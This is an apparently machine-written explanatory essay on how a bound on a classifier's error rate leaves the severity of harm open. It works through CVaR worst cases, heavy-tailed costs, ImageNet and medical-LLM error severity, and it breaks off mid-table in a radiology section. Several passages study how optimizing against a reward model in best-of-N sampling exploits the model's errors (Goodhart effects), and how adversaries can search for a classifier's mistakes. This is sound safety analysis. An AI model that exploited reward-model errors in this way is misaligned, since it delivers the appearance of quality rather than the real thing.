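# Error rate and severity of harm: what a bound on how often a classifier errs leaves open

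## What does a bound on a classifier's error rate promise?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories. A spam filter sorts emails, and a hospital triage program sorts arriving patients into those who need a doctor at once and those who can wait. Most classifiers today are made by machine learning, in which a program adjusts the rule to fit examples with known answers. All classifiers make mistakes, and the usual way to vouch for one is to put a bound on its error rate, the share of cases it gets wrong. Such bounds come from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well learned rules do on new cases. An error rate doesn't measure severity, which is how much harm a mistake does, so a classifier that seldom errs can do more harm than one that errs often. This matters whenever someone offers a low error rate as evidence that a system is safe.

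Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) sets out the standard model. Cases are drawn independently from a distribution, which fixes how common each kind of case is and what its right answer tends to be. The true error rate is the probability that the classifier errs on a new case from this distribution. Nobody can observe this rate, because nobody knows the distribution. A tester can observe the measured error rate, which is the share of cases in a test sample that the classifier gets wrong. The test sample is a set of n cases from the same distribution whose right answers the tester already has.

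The measured error rate is the average of the zero-one loss over the test sample, and the true rate is its average over the whole distribution. This loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats the measured rate as an estimate of the true rate. The estimate's uncertainty shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases. About 2,500 cases bring the standard deviation down to one percentage point, even if the true rate is near one half, where the estimate varies most.

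### A test without errors

The simplest guarantee concerns a classifier that passes its test with no errors at all. Fix the classifier, then draw n independent test cases. With probability at least 1 − δ over that draw, the following statement holds: if the classifier makes no error on the n cases, its true error rate is at most

ln(1/δ) / n.

To prove the bound, suppose the true error rate is above some number ε. The chance of a right answer on one case is then below 1 − ε, and the chance of n right answers in a row is below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Setting e^(−εn) equal to δ gives ε = ln(1/δ)/n. A classifier with an error rate above this ε therefore answers all n cases correctly with probability at most δ.

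If a classifier handles 300 test cases without an error and δ = 0.05, then ln(20) is about 3, so the error bound ε is about 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases without an error, and a bound of 0.01% about 30,000. Langford recommends bounds of this kind over the common practice of reporting the measured rate plus or minus two standard deviations. After a test with no errors, that practice gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had shown the classifier to be perfect. When errors do occur, the exact calculation uses the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. For example, a classifier that makes 38 errors in 100 cases has a true error rate between 30% and 47% at 90% confidence.

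The guarantee requires only two things. The test cases must be independent draws from the distribution that the classifier will face. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his model, and his example, predicting rain from daily weather records, satisfies it only roughly. The developer must also choose the classifier before seeing the test cases. Someone who tests 1,000 classifiers, each with a true error rate of 2%, should expect about two of them to make no mistakes on 300 cases, and the 1% bound is false for both. The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound when people follow it, not the probability that a particular classifier meets the bound.

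Within those conditions the result is strong. It assumes nothing about how the classifier works or what the distribution looks like.

### Harm as rate times severity

To get from errors to harm, give every case a cost C: the harm done if the classifier gets this case wrong, in one fixed unit. Suppose the classifier handles N cases, errs on K of them, and does a total harm of H. The harm per case is H/N, which is the same as (K/N) × (H/K). The first fraction is the share of errors and the second is the average cost of the errors. In terms of the distribution,

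expected harm = P(error) × E[C | error],

where E[C | error] is the average severity, taken over the errors alone. This average may differ a great deal from the average of C over all cases, because a classifier may err mostly on cheap cases or mostly on dear ones.

A bound on a classifier's error rate limits P(error). Its proof does not use C, the harm an error causes, so the bound would be the same if every error were a thousand times more harmful.

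Suppose a wrong answer from a hospital's triage classifier causes 1 unit of harm for 99% of patients, perhaps a needless wait. For 0.9% it causes 100 units, and for the remaining 0.1%, who will die if they aren't treated in time, it causes 10,000. The average of C over all patients is 0.99 + 0.9 + 10 = 11.89 units, of which the rarest group supplies 10. Suppose also that two versions of the classifier each have a true error rate of 1%. The first errs only on patients for whom an error causes 1 unit of harm, so its average severity is 1 and its expected harm is 0.01 units per patient. The second errs equally often on every kind of patient, so its average severity is 11.89 and its expected harm is about 0.12 units per patient, roughly twelve times as much. Errors concentrated in the rarest group would do far more harm still. Because the two versions have the same error rate, they have the same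 chance of passing a 300-case test.

The test sample may also miss the patients whom errors harm most. Among 300 patients drawn at random, about 297 belong to the group that errors harm least, and the chance that none belongs to the group they harm most is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. A classifier that misclassified every patient in that last group and classified everyone else correctly would therefore pass the test about three times in four. The 1% bound would also hold, since the classifier's error rate is only 0.1%.

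According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, risk analysts began using "risk" to mean the product of probability and severity with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 report on nuclear power, and this is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. If severity is the number of deaths, the risk of an accident is the expected number of deaths.

Recent work on AI uses the same split. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models as agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking actions such as issuing refunds. Its safety score is one minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the violations, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score as one that commits high-severity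 violations in 1%, so it is useful that the paper also reports the two factors separately. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability average, arguing that averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. In simulated customer service, the newest models broke rules markedly less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. However, the severity scale is coarse. Its highest weight is only four times its lowest, so the score could not reflect differences in harm as large as those in the triage example.

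*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes multiplying the failure rate on a benchmark by the prevalence of the relevant situations in real use and by the severity of each realized harm. It includes prevalence because benchmark prompts are seldom a random sample of what users type. For example, a failure rate on prompts written to provoke copyright violations holds only for prompts of that kind. In Langford's terms, the test cases come from the wrong distribution, and the measured rate has to be converted before it applies to deployment.

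### Safety and average loss

Zero-one loss ignores how much harm each error does. One could instead weight each error by its harm and bound the average, but Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) argue in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that even this is not always enough for safety. Following the philosopher Niklas Möller and his co-authors, they define safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about unwanted outcomes severe enough to count as harmful.

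Under the last part of the definition, an unwanted outcome less severe than a set threshold is a nuisance, not a safety matter. If the threshold in the triage example were 50 units, for instance, 99% of patients could not suffer a harm in this sense whatever the classifier did. With an error rate of 1%, all of the errors might be harms, or none of them.

The other part distinguishes risk from epistemic uncertainty. Under risk, the outcome is open but its probability distribution is known, so one can compute an expected loss. Under epistemic uncertainty, the distribution is unknown or only partly known because people lack knowledge that they could in principle obtain. Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, objects to the traditional view of safety as simply the inverse of risk because it leaves out such gaps in knowledge. Every risk figure is an estimate, and the estimate may be bad. Hansson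 (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives the example of a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer would still include the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that average loss is insufficient for several reasons. Common loss functions measure a distance between the predicted and the true answer, but the harm to people also depends on the case, since the same wrong label can be trivial for one patient and fatal for another. The data may not come from the distribution that the system will meet, and sometimes nobody can find out which distribution they came from. Even data from the right distribution include few or no examples of rare cases, so the classifier's answers there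 depend on the learning method's built-in assumptions. Their example is the first known death in over 130 million miles of automated driving, which resulted from an extremely rare combination of a high, white truck, a bright sky behind it, and an unlucky position of the vehicles across the road.

Their remaining reason is that an average over the distribution describes the long run, but a deployed system meets a finite number of cases. Suppose many hospitals each treat 1,000 patients with the triage classifier that errs equally often on every kind of patient. The expected harm is about 119 units per hospital. Around nine hospitals in ten would see only minor errors and end up with roughly 10 units. Most of the others would make one error that causes 100 units of harm and end up near 110, while about one in a hundred would make an error that causes 10,000. Those rare errors contribute about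 100 of the 119 units, so the average is well above the harm at most hospitals and far below the harm at the few where such an error occurs. Varshney (2016) concludes in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* that the maximum error matters more than the average for a diagnostic model used on a handful of patients.

A better loss would answer the complaint about abstract losses but not the other complaints, which concern the distribution and the use of an average. Some decision theorists hold, as Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge, that all uncertainty can be expressed as probabilities, and on that view the two halves of the pair's definition merge. The dispute changes little for an error bound. The bound assumes that the test cases come from the right distribution, and any doubt about that assumption, quantified or not, is additional to δ.

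Varshney exempts from his argument uses where a wrong answer does little harm and the system makes millions of decisions, such as picking a website's top news story. For these, he considers the average a sufficient target.

### When every harm has the same size

If every error does the same amount of harm, however large, only the frequency of errors matters. A bound on the error rate is then also a bound on expected harm, measured in units of the harm one error does.

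Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, work in this setting. Their problem is to decide whom to treat, with a drug or a social program, when treatment helps some people and hurts others. Each person has one of two outcomes, good or bad. A person suffers harm if the rule treats them, the outcome is bad, and it would have been good without treatment. The probability of this event is the harm rate, and the guarantee is that

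P(outcome under the rule is worse than outcome without treatment) ≤ a level chosen in advance.

If a bound limits each new person's probability of being harmed, the expected number harmed among m new people is at most m times that bound. Maximizing the average outcome would not protect individuals in this way. Jin and Egami imagine a treatment that benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. Someone maximizing the average outcome would treat the whole group.

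Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without treatment, so the method counts everyone whom treatment might have harmed or might harm. In data from a randomized experiment, these possible victims are the treated people with bad outcomes and the untreated people with good ones. The method scores a new person by how promising treatment looks for them. It then computes what share of a comparison group consists of possible victims who looked at least as promising, and it assigns treatment only if this share is no larger than the chosen level. The guarantee holds for samples of any size and doesn't require a correct model of the outcomes, but the new person must come from the same population as the data.

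Jin and Egami applied the method to an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. They set the level at 2.5% and counted a belief score below 50 after the conversation as the good outcome. Treating all 667 people in the test group would have given an estimated harm rate of 3.9%. Two versions of the method selected 605 and 615 of them for treatment, with estimated harm rates of 2.5% and 2.1%. Both kept most of the benefit, with about 25% of the group expected to end up below 50, compared with 27% if everyone were treated and 10% if no one were.

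The cutoff at 50 makes all harms count equally. Someone who would score 49 without the conversation and 51 after it counts as harmed, just like someone pushed from 10 to 90, while someone pushed from 60 to 95 does not count. No information about severity is lost this way when the outcome has only two values, as survival does. When the outcome is graded, the choice of cutoff determines how severity is treated before the guarantee is applied.

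## How much harm can a classifier do within its error bound?

When some errors do more harm than others, a bound on the error rate still limits the expected harm, but the limit depends on how harm is distributed across cases. Suppose a classifier errs on at most a fraction ε of cases. It does the most harm if it errs on the fraction ε of cases where an error would be most harmful, and its expected harm is then ε times the average harm of an error in those cases.

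Risk analysts call this kind of average the conditional value at risk. At tail fraction q, the conditional value at risk of the cost, written CVaR_q(C), is the average cost over the costliest fraction q of cases. The measure comes from finance, where C is the loss on a portfolio. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) gives a definition that also works when many cases share the same cost, by counting only part of a tied group. In the triage example, the costliest 0.5% of patients are the 0.1% for whom an error costs 10,000 units plus four ninths of the 0.9% for whom it costs 100. CVaR at q = 0.5% is therefore (0.001 × 10,000 + 0.004 × 100)/0.005 = 2,080 units.

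With this definition, the exact answer is

largest expected harm = ε × CVaR_ε(C).

To prove it, let w be the probability that the classifier errs on a given case, so that its error rate is E[w] ≤ ε and its expected harm is E[Cw]. Let t be the cost at the edge of the costliest fraction ε. Now build the worst classifier, with error probability w\*. It always errs when C > t and never errs when C < t. When C = t, it errs just often enough to bring its error rate to exactly ε. By the definition of CVaR, its expected harm is ε × CVaR_ε(C). For any other classifier within the error bound,

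E[Cw\*] − E[Cw] = E[(C − t)(w\* − w)] + t(ε − E[w]).

The product (C − t)(w\* − w) is never negative. Where C > t, w\* is 1 and both factors are at least zero; where C < t, w\* is 0 and both are at most zero. The remaining term can't be negative either, because t ≥ 0 and E[w] ≤ ε. So no classifier within the bound does more harm than the one that errs on the cases where errors do the most harm. Acerbi and Tasche use the same comparison to prove that CVaR never falls as the tail fraction shrinks.

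If m cases are equally likely and the bound allows n errors, a classifier does the most harm by erring on the n cases where errors are most harmful. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) gives this finite version, with CVaR at tail fraction n/m as the largest average over any n of the m cases. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of a given size. The most harmful classifier within an error bound therefore errs on every case in the subpopulation that errors harm most.

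### The triage example at 1%

With a 1% error rate, the triage classifier did 0.01 units of expected harm per patient when all its errors were minor, and about 0.119 when its errors were unrelated to severity. In the worst case, it errs on everyone in the two groups for which errors are most harmful, which together make up 1% of patients. The expected harm is then 0.001 × 10,000 + 0.009 × 100 = 10.9 units per patient. A classifier that was wrong about every patient would do 11.89 units, so the worst classifier with 99% accuracy does 92% as much harm as one with 0% accuracy.

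Lowering the error bound ε to 0.1% still leaves a worst case of 10 units, because the classifier can misjudge every case in the rarest group. The worst case falls in proportion to ε only when ε is below 0.1%. A hospital that wants assurance that the harm is no more than 0.119 units, whatever the pattern of errors, needs an error bound of about 0.0012%. Establishing that bound at 95% confidence takes roughly 250,000 test cases without an error, compared with 300 for a bound of 1%.

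### Bounds that need less knowledge of the costs

Computing CVaR_ε(C) requires knowing how harm is distributed among the most harmful fraction ε of cases, and often nobody knows this. Two weaker bounds require less information.

If no error can cause more harm than C_max, the expected harm is at most ε × C_max. Beyond ε, this bound requires only C_max, and it is exact when errors on the most harmful fraction ε of cases would each cause harm C_max.

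The other bound replaces the ceiling with a moment, meaning the average of some power of the cost. Let W be 1 if the classifier errs and 0 otherwise. For any p > 1, Hölder's inequality states that

E[CW] ≤ (E[C^p])^(1/p) × (E[W^r])^(1/r), where 1/p + 1/r = 1.

Since W is only ever 0 or 1, W^r is the same as W, and its average is the error rate. Hence

expected harm ≤ (E[C^p])^(1/p) × ε^(1 − 1/p).

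To use the Hölder bound, one must know an upper limit M on E[C^p] for some p above 1. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume a limit of this kind on the losses of learned models, with a power between 1 and 2. As p approaches 1, the bound approaches the average of C over all cases, which does not depend on ε. As p grows, the bound approaches ε × C_max.

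In the triage example E[C²] is about 100,091, and the bounds on harm per patient come out as follows.

| Error bound ε | Exact worst case | ε × C_max | Hölder bound, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9 | 100 | 31.6 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 3.2 |

At an error rate of 1%, both of the weaker bounds are useless because they exceed E[C], the 11.89 units of harm that a classifier would do if it were wrong about everyone. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) notes that the CVaR of a nonnegative quantity is at most its mean divided by the tail fraction, so the exact worst case, ε × CVaR_ε(C), can never exceed E[C].

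A sample of cases is a poor basis for estimating M. If a tester's 300 patients happen to include nobody from the rarest group, the tester would estimate E[C²] at about 90 instead of 100,000. Some knowledge of the possible harms has to come from outside the sample.

### Costs with a heavy tail

In the triage example, no error causes more than 10,000 units of harm. Other harms have no obvious ceiling, and the standard model for them is the Pareto distribution. If the minimum harm is 1, the chance that a case causes more than x units of harm is x^(−a) for every x above 1. A smaller tail index a means a heavier tail, in which large harms become rare more slowly.

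The worst case takes two steps. A fraction ε of cases cost more than t when t^(−a) = ε, so t = ε^(−1/a). The part of a Pareto distribution above t is again a Pareto distribution, with minimum t and the same index, and its mean is t × a/(a − 1). This gives the formula for CVaR that Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018) prove in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, and multiplying it by ε gives

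largest expected harm = a/(a − 1) × ε^(1 − 1/a), for a > 1.

| Tail index a | Average cost of a case | Worst case at ε = 1% | Share of all possible harm | Effect of a thousandfold cut in ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.07 | 5% | worst case falls 100-fold |
| 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 10% | 32-fold |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.65 | 22% | 10-fold |
| 1.16 | 7.25 | 3.8 | 53% | 2.6-fold |

At a = 1.5 the exponent is 1/3, so cutting the error rate a thousandfold, from 1% to 0.001%, reduces the worst-case harm only tenfold, from 0.65 to 0.065. If errors occurred at the same rate but fell independently of severity, the expected harm would be ε × a/(a − 1), and the same cut would reduce it a thousandfold.

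The Hölder bound is looser here. The average of C^p is finite only for p below a, so the bound shrinks more slowly than the true worst case as ε falls. With a = 1.5, p = 1.25 and ε = 1%, the bound is 1.67, while the true worst case is 0.65.

If a is 1 or less, the average severity is infinite. Any error bound above zero then allows infinite expected harm, even from a classifier whose errors are unrelated to severity.

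### Taleb on forecasts and payoffs

The same arithmetic underlies a complaint in Taleb's *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2020). A binary forecast concerns whether an event will happen, while a payoff is what someone gains or loses, which depends on how large the event is. Taleb describes a trader who expects the market to rise but has bet on a fall. The trader sees no contradiction, because a fall, though less likely, might be very large.

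Let f be the probability density of some quantity x, such as the size of a loss. Let K be the threshold above which people speak of a disaster, and let g(x) be the impact of an event of size x. Taleb compares two integrals:

I₁ = ∫ g(x) f(x) dx, taken from K to infinity,

I₂ = g(K) × ∫ f(x) dx, taken over the same range.

I₁ is the expected impact of events above the threshold K. I₂ is the probability of such an event times the impact of an event right at the threshold. The two are equal if the impact g is constant above K, as with a bet that pays a fixed sum. Taleb argues that psychologists and economists routinely use I₂ where they need I₁, and then accuse people of overestimating rare dangers when those people may have judged the expected damage correctly.

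When g(x) = x, the ratio I₁/I₂ tends to 1 as K grows for thin-tailed quantities, such as those with a normal distribution. For a normal distribution, the ratio is about 1.4 at a threshold that one case in ten exceeds, and about 1.06 at a threshold that one in 10,000 exceeds. For a power law with tail index a above 1, the ratio tends to a/(a − 1), which is greater than 1. The 80/20 pattern, in which a fifth of cases account for four fifths of the total, corresponds to an index of about 1.16 and a ratio above 7.

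If x is the harm from a case and a fraction ε of cases cause harm greater than K, then I₁ is the worst-case harm derived above, and I₂ is ε times the harm from the mildest case in that group. Someone who reasons that "at most 1% of cases go wrong, and a bad case causes about K in harm" has computed I₂. Under an 80/20 pattern, the true worst case is seven times as large.

Uncertainty about the tail raises the average of a/(a − 1), because this ratio rises more when a falls than it drops when a rises by the same amount. If a is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the average ratio is about 4.1, compared with 3 at the midpoint of 1.5. Probability and impact can even move in opposite directions. In Taleb's example of a lognormal distribution with a fixed mean, as the spread grows, the probability of exceeding the mean falls toward zero, while the share of the expected value that comes from outcomes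 above the mean approaches 100%.

Taleb also explains that error rates are convenient because a tally of right and wrong answers has an approximately normal distribution once there are enough of them, even when the underlying quantity has a very heavy tail. The tally therefore stabilizes quickly, while the total damage does not. But he accepts binary measures where the outcome really is binary, such as whether a single patient survives. His argument is strongest where the number of people hurt by one error can vary widely, as in his examples of wars, earthquakes and market crashes.

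### Is the worst case realistic?

The worst case requires errors to track costs perfectly. In general,

expected harm = P(error) × E[C] + Cov(error, C),

where the covariance is positive if the classifier errs more often on costly cases and negative if it errs less often on them. The figure of 0.119 units for the triage classifier assumes a covariance of zero. There are two main reasons to expect a positive one.

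Cases where an error does serious harm are often rare, so a learned model has few examples of them. Training also usually includes regularization, which limits how closely a model fits a few unusual examples. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) point out in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that regularization pushes estimates toward zero where data are scarce. A triage model trained this way to predict each patient's danger could easily underestimate it for the rarest group. If the model made that whole group wait, it would come close to the worst case, however well it did on everyone else.

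The other reason is that something may be searching for the model's mistakes, deliberately or not. Bastani and colleagues give a simple case in which a planner chooses a dose between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises in a straight line up to a dose of 0.99, then drops to zero at 1. A straight line fitted to many randomly chosen doses has a typical error below 6% of the peak benefit. But the fitted line keeps rising, so the planner picks a dose of 1, where the model predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit and the actual benefit is zero. Moving the peak closer to 1 can make the average error as small as one likes, but the planner still picks a dose of 1 and gets no benefit.

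They found the same effect in a simulation of assigning refugees to cities by predicted employment. They built the data so that no assignment could beat a random one, yet the standard method still estimated gains of around 60%, because the optimizer had selected the pairs of refugee and city for which the model overestimated employment.

The amount of search is easy to control in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers, a reward model trained to predict how good an answer is scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. Let s be the reward model's root mean squared error on the answers that the language model ordinarily writes. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that, up to constants, the chosen answer falls short of a good reference policy by at most s√N plus a term that shrinks like 1/N. The paper also proves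 a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors, showing that for any N there are problems on which the shortfall grows like s√N. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and s is 0.01, the s√N term reaches 1, the entire range, at N = 10,000.

The factor √N comes from the Hölder bound with p = 2. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove the general version, in which the average error after optimization is at most s times a coverage factor. To compute this factor, take the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, average the squared ratios over the old distribution, and take the square root. The factor is large when the optimized system favors answers that were rare in the reward model's training data. For best-of-N it is at most √N, because choosing the best of N answers makes any particular answer at most N times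 as likely as before.

Huang and colleagues observed the decline on a set of grade-school math problems, where accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. They also designed a method that is less likely to choose answers the language model seldom writes, and its guarantee doesn't worsen as N grows. But they prove that every method of choosing answers has a shortfall of at least a quarter of s times a coverage factor on some problems.

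These lower bounds show what can happen, not what usually does, and much depends on the tail of the model's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens when someone maximizes a measure equal to the true goal plus an error. If the error is independent of the goal and both have normal distributions, strongly maximizing the measure does almost no damage. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal, the very highest measured values come mostly from error. For such errors, their rule of thumb is not to select more narrowly than the top 14% of options, even when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.99. In their worst example, the error averages zero and has a small variance at every level of the goal, but the outcome still becomes unboundedly bad because the error has its heaviest tail where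 outcomes are worst.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reach a similar dividing line in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and then measure the tails of real reward models. The scores from two open models looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text, which is some evidence against assuming the worst. But their reassuring result for light tails requires errors to be independent of quality, and they doubt that this holds in practice.

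Without independence, light tails may not be enough. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers normally distributed scores, with wrong answers scoring lower on average than right ones but varying more. In this case, best-of-N helps at first but eventually hurts. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, the highest-scoring wrong answer matches the highest-scoring right one at an N of roughly 3,000. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case of dependence in which a lighter tail makes the true goal collapse faster.

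People who gain by fooling a classifier can also search for its errors. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves that, for a toy dataset of points on spheres, any model with even a small error rate has a short average distance from a point to the nearest error. A low error rate then gives little protection against someone who can alter a case slightly until the classifier gets it wrong. Search can also raise the harm above the worst case computed earlier, because that calculation holds the distribution of cases fixed. If the triage classifier misjudges everyone in the rarest group, and someone sends it only patients from that group, the harm is 10,000 units per patient instead of 10.9.

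The covariance may also be negative. The cases where an error would do the most harm can be the easiest to classify, as when a patient in cardiac arrest is harder to misjudge than one with a vague pain. Developers who know which errors matter can also collect more examples of those cases, and hospitals can have a nurse check them. Suppose such measures bring the error rate in the two higher-harm groups of the triage example down to 0.1%, while the overall rate stays at 1%. The expected harm is then about 0.02 units per patient, a sixth of what it would be if errors were unrelated to harm. Determining whether the covariance is positive or negative requires separate error rates for low-harm and high-harm cases, because the overall rate is compatible with either.

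## Do classifiers that err less also make milder errors?

A low error rate would be better evidence of safety if classifiers that err less also made milder errors. Two quantities matter here, and they can move in opposite directions. The severe-error rate is the share of all cases on which a classifier makes a severe error. The severe share is the share of its errors that are severe. By definition,

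severe-error rate = error rate × severe share.

Suppose an update lowers a classifier's error rate from 10% to 5% and its severe-error rate from 1% to 0.8%. Severe errors are now rarer, but they make up 16% of all errors, up from 10%. When severity is a number instead of a yes or no, the same distinction applies between average severity, which is taken over errors only, and expected harm, which is taken over all cases.

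### Image recognition

The longest record comes from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. The categories belong to WordNet, a tree of nouns in which breeds of dog sit under "dog", which sits under broader kinds of animal. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) measured the severity of an error by the distance up the tree from the true category to the first one that also contains the predicted category. By this measure, mistaking one breed of dog for another is less severe than mistaking a dog for a lamppost. The paper compared well-known neural networks and found that the error rate had fallen greatly over the years but the severity of the errors had hardly changed. Severe errors per photograph had therefore fallen roughly in proportion to all errors. The organizers of the ImageNet competition had once reported a distance per photograph as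 well, but dropped it because it ranked the entries in the same order as the error rate.

Bertinetto and colleagues then tried to make errors milder by changing how the networks learn. One method, soft labels, gives a network partial credit during training for answers close to the right one. These are results on iNaturalist, a set of photographs of 1,010 species:

| Training method | Error rate | Average distance per error | Average distance per photograph |
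|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| Soft labels, little partial credit | 44.0% | 2.35 | 1.03 |
| Soft labels, more partial credit | 55.5% | 2.10 | 1.16 |

With more partial credit, the average error became 14% milder, but errors became so much more common that the average distance per photograph rose by 8%.

Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues explained the pattern in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021). If a classifier makes 100 errors with an average severity of 5, and a new version makes the same 100 plus 50 new ones of severity 1, the average falls to 3.7 although the total rises from 500 to 550. When they counted errors at each level of severity, the networks trained for milder errors made about as many severe errors as those with standard training, and many more mild ones. When they averaged severity over all photographs instead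 of only the misclassified ones, standard training did nearly as well as the best method. They also tried leaving the network unchanged and choosing the label with the lowest expected distance, which helped only marginally. They proved that this rule can't change the answer when the network gives one label a probability above one half, as modern networks usually do.

Distance in a tree is a crude measure of severity, so Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, had a panel of five people judge errors directly. The panel reviewed all 676 apparent errors that ViT-3B, an image model with three billion parameters, made on about 20,000 ImageNet photographs. In 298 cases, the model's answer was right or debatable, or the official label was at fault. The panel rated 40.7% of the other 378 as major, meaning that a person who understood the categories would find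 the answer obviously wrong. For example, it rated mistaking dough for a jigsaw puzzle as major and confusing two breeds of large white dog as minor.

A more accurate model, Greedy Soups, made 249 real errors, of which 35.7% were major. The number of major errors fell from about 155 to 89, so major errors per photograph fell by over 40%. The share of errors that were major also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.20). With so few errors, the test would have missed a drop of less than about eight percentage points.

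Vasudevan and colleagues also collected 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models made major errors. Of those four, the model with the lowest overall accuracy got the most photographs right, with 24. Newer models with high accuracy did better, and the best got 42 right. The group found no statistical evidence that major errors disappear first as models get stronger.

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, reached a more favorable conclusion from a much larger sample. Their program checks each error against a list of possible explanations, starting with the mildest. The official labels may overlap or omit an object that is in the picture. The model may have confused two similar categories, or chosen the nearest category for an object that has no category of its own. The object may be an unusual example of its kind,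 or its surroundings may have misled the model, as when it labels a picture of a ski mask and mountains "ski". An error that none of these explains counts as severe. Across 962 models, the share of errors that were severe fell as accuracy rose. For man-made objects, it fell about three times as fast once accuracy passed roughly 93%. At equal accuracy, models trained on more images had a smaller share of severe errors.

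Differences in measurement may explain much of the disagreement. One photograph shows an ox, a barn and a fence but is labeled only "ox". If a model outputs "fence", it has correctly identified something in the picture, but tree distance counts the answer as a severe error. Peychev and colleagues found that missing labels account for up to 60% of apparent errors, and for a larger share in more accurate models. When Bertinetto and colleagues compared networks, these false errors could have hidden a decline in the severity of real errors.

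The program's definition of severity also differed from the panel's. Of the same 378 errors by ViT-3B, the program classified 16% as severe, while the panel rated 41% as major. The panel rated some errors as major even though they had an excuse, including some in which the model named an object that was not there, apparently because the image showed that object's usual surroundings. When several excuses apply, the program also assigns the mildest.

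None of these scales measures harm. In a biological tree, a deadly mushroom can be a short climb from an edible one.

### Medical advice

Doctors can rate the harm itself. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. The 2026 version has 100 cases in ten specialties, and ten variants of each case with changes that should not affect the advice. For these cases the team listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, and three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 means that omitting the action could do severe harm, and 1 means that taking it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 mean moderate harm, 7 and 3 mean mild harm, and middle ratings mean that neither choice is clearly better. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors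 rated the harm as severe.

The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems. Giving no advice could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the systems' severe errors.

A system that does nothing makes no wrong recommendations, so a count of wrong recommendations would give it a perfect score. Nearly all the models scored worse on including necessary actions than on avoiding harmful ones. Making such a model recommend fewer actions could therefore lower its rate of wrong recommendations but raise its severe-error rate, because it could omit more necessary actions.

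These percentages assume that someone treats the advice as complete and follows it. The grading program often marked an action as missing when the advice only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up. The eightfold gap between systems is still informative, because language models had already reached top scores on older tests of medical knowledge, and those scores can no longer be used to distinguish a system with a 3% severe-error rate from one with a 25% rate.

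The benchmark's overall score can't show whether more accurate systems make milder errors, because it already weights mild errors by 1, moderate errors by 8 and severe errors by 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights to keep the ranking of systems stable, not because they estimated severe harm to be 24 times as bad as mild harm.

### Accuracy and high-risk errors in radiology

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, measured accuracy and severity on the same answers. They put 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 language models. A radiologist had marked in advance every option that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if a doctor acted on it. They counted choosing any of these options as a high-risk error.

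Each model answered under six conditions. In standard retrieval, the model received text from one search of a radiology reference site. In agentic retrieval, it received a report that another program compiled through several steps of searching and reasoning. The severe share is the high-risk rate divided by the error rate.

| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors, per question | Severe share of errors |
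|---|---|---|---|
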